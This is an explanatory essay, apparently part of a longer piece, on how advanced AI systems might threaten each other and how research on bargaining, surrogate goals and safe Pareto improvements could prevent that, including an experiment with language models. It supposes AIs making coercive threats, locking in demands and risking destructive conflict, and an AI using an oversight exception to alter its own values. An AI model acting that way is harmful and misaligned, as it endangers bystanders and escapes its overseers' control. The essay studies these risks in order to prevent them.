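It can be hard to tell a threat from an offer. A farmer who has always kept his animals badly and wants money to stop is making an offer, but if he bought the farm hoping that someone would pay him to close it, he is making a threat. To know which it is, Bob would have to know what the farmer would have done if nobody were willing to pay, which is Ord's problem of counterfactual trust again.

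### Why rational parties still fight

Carrying out a threat leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations for why rational states still go to war.

One is private information. Suppose two states dispute 100 units, and a war would give the winner all of them but use up 10 units of each side's resources. The first state thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival is weak and would win half the time, and a 20% chance that it is strong and would win 80% of the time. A weak rival would accept 40 units, but a strong one would insist on 70. If the first state offers 70, it keeps 30. If it offers 40, it keeps 60 when the rival is weak and can expect 10 from a war when the rival is strong, an average of 50. So it offers 40 and accepts a 20% chance of war. A strong rival can't prevent this by announcing its strength,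 because a weak one would say the same.

Fearon's second explanation is the commitment problem, which also makes it hard for a future winner to promise to share. The third is that the parties may be fighting over something they can't divide, such as a holy site. He found this less convincing, because the side that gives way can usually get something else in return.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily solve these problems. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments came close to nuclear war even though they would probably have preferred complete surrender. Two very capable AI systems might disagree about what deal is acceptable, or one might mistake the other's sincere threat for a bluff.

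Bargaining theory itself offers competing standards. When a law capped the developer's share at 65 units, Nash's solution gave the developer all 65, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave it 57 and the public 43. If each side's AI committed to the rule that favoured its client, together they would demand 108 of the 100 units. Negotiating over which rule to use would lead to the same disagreement, because each rule favours one side.

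People seem to learn different standards too. Torges cites experiments in which one person proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western university students' average offers were usually 42% to 48%, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. This is only suggestive evidence about AI systems that different developers have trained separately. Torges thinks the developers should agree on compatible bargaining methods early, before they know whom each method would favour.

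### Commitments made in the dark

Advanced AI systems may be able to bind themselves more firmly than people can, for instance by handing over to a successor that has to follow fixed instructions. This would help them keep promises, but it could also make conflict more likely. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

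The AIs could each promise to back down if their demands turned out to clash. But an AI that was known to back down would give its rival a reason to demand more, so each might prefer to make its demand unconditional.

DiGiovanni's 2026 model for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent severe conflict and suffering, divides such a contest into two phases. In the first, each AI can commit to bargaining rules, such as never accepting less than half. It can also seek or avoid information about the other's commitments, or spend more time thinking. This phase ends when both know exactly which bargaining procedure the other has chosen.

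In the second phase, the procedures produce demands and plans for what to do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the resource. If they are incompatible, such as when one AI demands 50% and the other 70%, each follows its plan, which may mean walking away or fighting.

A party's procedure can depend on the other side's procedure. In DiGiovanni's example, an AI demands everything if it can prove that its rival would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. An AI might therefore refuse to look at its rival's commitments, since the rival gains nothing from a commitment that can't influence anyone, but this is dangerous if both AIs refuse.

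Many models of bargaining assume that the parties reach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. (This is different from the Nash bargaining solution.) DiGiovanni's model doesn't imply that they will reach one, because it doesn't assume that they predict each other's commitments correctly.

Suppose each of two AIs can demand 60 or 40 units out of 100, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. An AI does better by demanding 60 if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to demand 40. If both put that chance at 70%, both demand 60 and get nothing. Each made the best choice given what it believed, but the result is not an equilibrium, since either would have done better by demanding 40.

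The model shows how such failures could happen, but it doesn't estimate how often they would. It covers only two AIs at a time, so neither has a wider reputation to protect, and it leaves out private information and the choices of human developers. DiGiovanni has promised a fuller argument for dropping the equilibrium assumption, and many game theorists would want to see that argument before dropping the assumption themselves.

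### What 1% could cost

Forethought asks what would happen to the value of the future if a small but meaningful share of all resources went to carrying out threats. The answer depends on which moral view is correct. On an *unbounded* view, more good things always make the future better, while on a *bounded* view there is a limit to how good it can get.

Forethought gives no figures, so the ones here are made up. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. People use 10 of them, or 1%, to carry out threats, and fill the rest with good things except where noted in the table. On the bounded views, 10 galaxies of good things are enough to reach the limit. For each view, the table shows the value of the future as a percentage of the value of the best possible future.

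| Moral view | A bad galaxy cancels 1 good one | It cancels 10 | It cancels 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 98% | 89% | −1% |
| Unbounded, but only 100 galaxies contain what the view values | 9% | 0% | −90% |
| Bounded, with bad subtracted from good before the limit applies | 100% | 100% | −100% |
| Bounded, with good and bad counted separately and an equal limit on each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bounded, with good and bad counted separately and no limit on the bad | 0% | −900% | −9,900% |

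The last two rows are the most surprising. When a view counts good and bad separately, the first 10 good galaxies reach the limit on good. The other 980 add nothing, so they can't make up for the 10 bad ones. If the limits on good and bad are equal, the future's total value is zero, even though good galaxies outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

Forethought reaches similar conclusions without numbers. It expects a mostly great future on bounded views that subtract bad from good before applying the bound, unless bad things count for much more than good ones. If they do, it thinks a mostly great future is unlikely on both bounded and unbounded views. On an unbounded view that doesn't give bad things extra weight, the outcome is uncertain, mainly because people with other aims may control most of the resources.

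Bad things could count for more than good things if the correct moral view gives priority to preventing suffering. They might also take fewer resources to produce, so that a galaxy could hold more suffering than happiness. Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires large sacrifices. If nobody carried out threats, trade would bring about a mostly great future on all views except the unbounded, linear ones.

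### Refusing to pay

Bob could adopt a policy of never giving in. Alice gains 30 units if he pays and loses 1 if he refuses and she carries out the threat, so threatening him is worthwhile only if she thinks he is more than about 3% likely to pay. If Bob can convince her that the chance is lower than that, she has no reason to threaten him.

The policy has to be believable, and Alice has to know about it before she commits. If she has already committed to carrying out every threat and Bob has committed to refusing every demand, they get the worst outcome in the table. Someone who relies on threats might punish people who adopt such policies, to discourage others. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that this punishment would target what those people really care about. Since threats are hard to tell from offers, a strict policy of refusal could also make Bob turn down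 good trades.

### Making threats illegal

A law against threats would protect people who can't make their refusals believable. Forethought doubts that everyone would agree to a law that reliably worked, or that such a law would last. People who expect to gain from threats have a reason to oppose it. A court would also have to decide whether Alice was threatening Bob or just liked mistreating animals.

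The law could avoid the question of motive by banning the mistreatment. A ban works best for harms that nearly everyone condemns. It would be harder to protect someone who thinks a single settlement spoils the cosmos, because the law would have to stop everyone else from settling space. Among great powers, a ban would also need the kind of enforcement that sharing treaties lack.

### Giving the threatener something harmless to aim at

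Baumann suggests that an agent who fears threats could adopt a *surrogate goal*, a goal it didn't previously care about. In his example, Alice might receive a death threat, so she makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A blackmailer can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out the threat, she survives.

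People can't easily change their goals like this, but a developer might be able to change an AI's. Bob could have his AI care as much about Alice burning one unit of her own money as about her mistreating the animals. Alice could then threaten to burn the money and be as likely to get her 30 units as before. If the AI refused and she carried out the threat, she would still lose 1 unit, but Bob would lose nothing instead of 50.

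Several conditions have to hold:

- Alice must believe that the AI really has the new goal.
- The goal must not affect the AI's behaviour when nobody is making a threat.
- The new threat should be about as attractive to Alice as the old one. If it is less attractive, she will keep threatening the animals, and if it is much more attractive, Bob will receive more threats.

The last condition is especially hard to meet because only Alice may know how much carrying out each threat would hurt her. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) gives the example of damage to her reputation. Mistreating animals might ruin it while burning money would not, and Bob can't adjust the surrogate goal precisely without knowing how much she cares about her reputation.

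Even a perfect surrogate goal doesn't stop extortion, since Bob's AI may still pay the 30 units. Surrogate goals may also fail when several people share a concern. If each member of a family adopts a different surrogate goal, a blackmailer who wants to pressure them all at once may go back to threatening the person they all love.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could follow such a goal. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertisements about someone's business, and a matching threat to burn $100. They wanted to make a model as likely to give in to the second threat as it had been to the first.

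Telling the model about the surrogate goal worked poorly, and training it on examples worked best. A method with three separate prompts worked almost as well as training. The model first detected a threat to burn money, then translated it into the ordinary threat, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original. This method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, the method changed the model's choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

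These results are encouraging but narrow. The researchers used models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. In early tests, some models never gave in to threats and others often gave in to even pointless ones, so the researchers had to add instructions to get usable behaviour. They tested only the target's response, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real threatener would switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues don't know what the matching response should be when the target can fight back, for example with advertisements of its own, or when a threat involves a third party.

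### Making conflict less costly without changing who wins

A surrogate goal is an example of a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to the way parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. The parties can accept such a change without agreeing on what is fair or predicting who would have won.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. If one driver dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the one who swerves gets 1. Tossing a coin for who swerves would give each an average of 3. But a driver who is sure that the other will swerve expects 5 and refuses the coin toss. If both drivers are sure of this, they may crash.

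Instead, the drivers could each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and sign a binding agreement about what to do next. In this version of the game, the second driver can also make a large concession that gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never do this voluntarily, but the agreement can require it and require the first driver to give back some of the 8.

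| What they write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9 each | −2 each |
| One writes "dare", the other "swerve" | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3 each | 4 each |

If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve, with an average payoff of −2. No result is worse for either driver than before, and most are better. The drivers also have no reason to become more reckless. The gain from daring when the other swerves falls from 2 to 1, and the loss from daring when the other dares falls from 10 to 5. Because both halve, daring is worthwhile at the same odds as before.

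Rival AIs could use the same idea to limit a war. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of their successor. One demands half the influence, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. They could keep these demands but agree that if the talks fail, they will fight without the device. They might even simulate the war and accept the result.

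A party might demand more once failure would do less harm, so DiGiovanni expects others to join only if they can verify that it would have demanded just as much if they hadn't joined. To do that, they would have to check what an AI would have done in a situation that never occurred. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) gives conditions under which each party would choose to take part. But according to DiGiovanni, the proof assumes that the parties commit independently and don't expect those who stay out to bargain harder against those who join.

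The parties also have to choose one of many possible improvements, and they may disagree about which. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on randomly generated games, allowing payments between the players made improvements more common and larger. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose an improvement, because they can move gains from one player to the other.

Developers could rule out these options by accident. DiGiovanni imagines an AI that must never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further threats. DiGiovanni suggests making an exception for this case and thinks it would add little risk. But developers would need to be sure that an AI couldn't use the exception to make other changes to its values.

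### A small literature

Oesterheld first proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann wrote the first blog post about them in 2017. Much of the later work comes from the same small group of researchers. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no experiments before their own.

Forethought, which has not studied the problem closely itself, says very little has been published on threats in general, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. This caution may be sensible, but it means outsiders can't tell whether someone has privately answered an objection or found a worse problem.

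The claim that caring about something gives others a way to hurt you needs little evidence. Whether the protections would work is much less certain, since few independent critics have examined them and nobody has tried them in a dispute with real stakes. None of these works estimates what share of resources would go to carrying out threats, so the 1% in the galaxy example could be far too high or far too low.
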